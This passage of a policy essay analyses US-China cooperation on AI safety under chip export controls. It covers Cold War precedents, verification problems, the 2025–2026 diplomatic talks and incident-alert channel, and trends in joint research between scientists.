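Bucknall and colleagues also argue that a country can share some safety methods without giving up much. They cite Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) for a Cold War example. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. This is a good precedent for sharing incident reports or a method of securing model weights. It is a weaker precedent for sharing training methods, because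 making a model more reliable also makes it a better product, while the devices did not make nuclear weapons more powerful.

Sceptics worry about what a rival would learn. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republicans on two House committees counted nearly 9,000 publications that had co-authors at Chinese institutions and came from research funded by the US military or intelligence agencies. The count alone does not show how much know-how China gained beyond what was published.

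False assurance is a harder problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without leaving the inspected country vulnerable, and that for many weapons no level of inspection does both. If the same is true of AI, an agreement could lead the more honest country to slow down while the other cheats. That risk is a good reason not to sign an agreement nobody can check, but also a reason to do the research, since better tools could make an acceptable level of inspection possible.

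Some sceptics also fear that Beijing will demand weaker chip controls in return for talking about safety. There is little sign of such a deal so far. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump promised to allow sales of the H200 chip, but that was before the two governments began their current AI talks, and his administration has since tightened the rules on remote access.

Chinese officials say the controls are an obstacle. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the problems. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in *Cooperation for AI Safety Must Transcend Geopolitical Interference* (2025) that safety work should be kept separate from the rivalry. China has an obvious interest in getting the controls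 lifted, but the complaint has some substance, because Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would use the register of chips only to check an agreement.

Others believe that controls make cooperation more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should first secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from their adversaries, and then use that lead to bring other countries into an arrangement on the democracies' terms. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the first step even if the second failed.

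US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May, about the talks with China, that Beijing was interested in AI guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That is possible, but China had been calling for international cooperation on AI since at least 2023, and it has its own reasons to fear AI that people cannot control.

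The chips may also be losing their value as leverage. In November, Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China, which is trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. But if China keeps refusing to buy, Washington gains little by offering to sell.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The leaders of the United States and China began discussing AI only in 2023, when President Biden met Xi. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

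Under Trump, the Treasury and China's trade negotiators took over the subject. Lawder reported that at the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

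Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip controls. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including out-of-control agents and non-state hackers, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Xi and Trump approved the plan during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

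The following weeks showed how closely the talks and the controls now overlap:

- On November 6, He Lifeng expressed serious concern to Bessent about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's account of the call does not mention chips.
- On November 10, Bessent described the agenda for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event and called for more cooperation in science and technology, as 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports.
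- On November 16, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips.
- On November 19, the rule took effect, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Their disputes over chips and export controls remained open, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported.

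The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way for either country to check that the other complies. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview he praised the new limits on remote access.

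It remains unclear whether officials held the dialogue round planned for November. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen were about what the presidents had agreed, so he could have made them even if no experts had met to compare testing methods. The incident channel also lacks basic details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

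These events suggest that talks can continue under export controls, since Xi met Trump on the day the new rule took effect. They are much weaker evidence that joint research can. Comparing general testing methods and sending warnings should rarely require a license, so the two governments have not yet had to decide whether to license anything for safety reasons. They would have to make that decision before running even a small verification experiment on controlled chips.

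### Scientists' meetings and joint papers

Scientists have gone further than their governments, partly because they speak only for themselves. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they named verification as a subject for joint research. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

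These meetings mostly produce statements, so export controls hardly affect them. They may have helped prepare for the official talks, since participants were worried about runaway agents long before Bessent raised the subject, but that is hard to prove. Other contacts are more fragile, as the dispute over NeurIPS's sanctions clause showed.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2022 survey which found that American and Chinese researchers published more AI research together than those of any other two countries. But an analysis cited by The Wire China found that this collaboration had peaked in 2019. The first controls on AI chips came in October 2022, so they cannot have started the decline. The pandemic, stricter visa rules and American investigations of scientists with ties to China are more likely causes.

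The controls may have worsened the decline, but the available figures on safety research do not show whether they did. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their count of joint safety papers ends just as the controls begin. A better test would compare joint AI safety papers since 2023 with joint papers in a field that does not need advanced chips, such as pure mathematics. If both fell equally, politics and travel would be more likely explanations than the chip rules.
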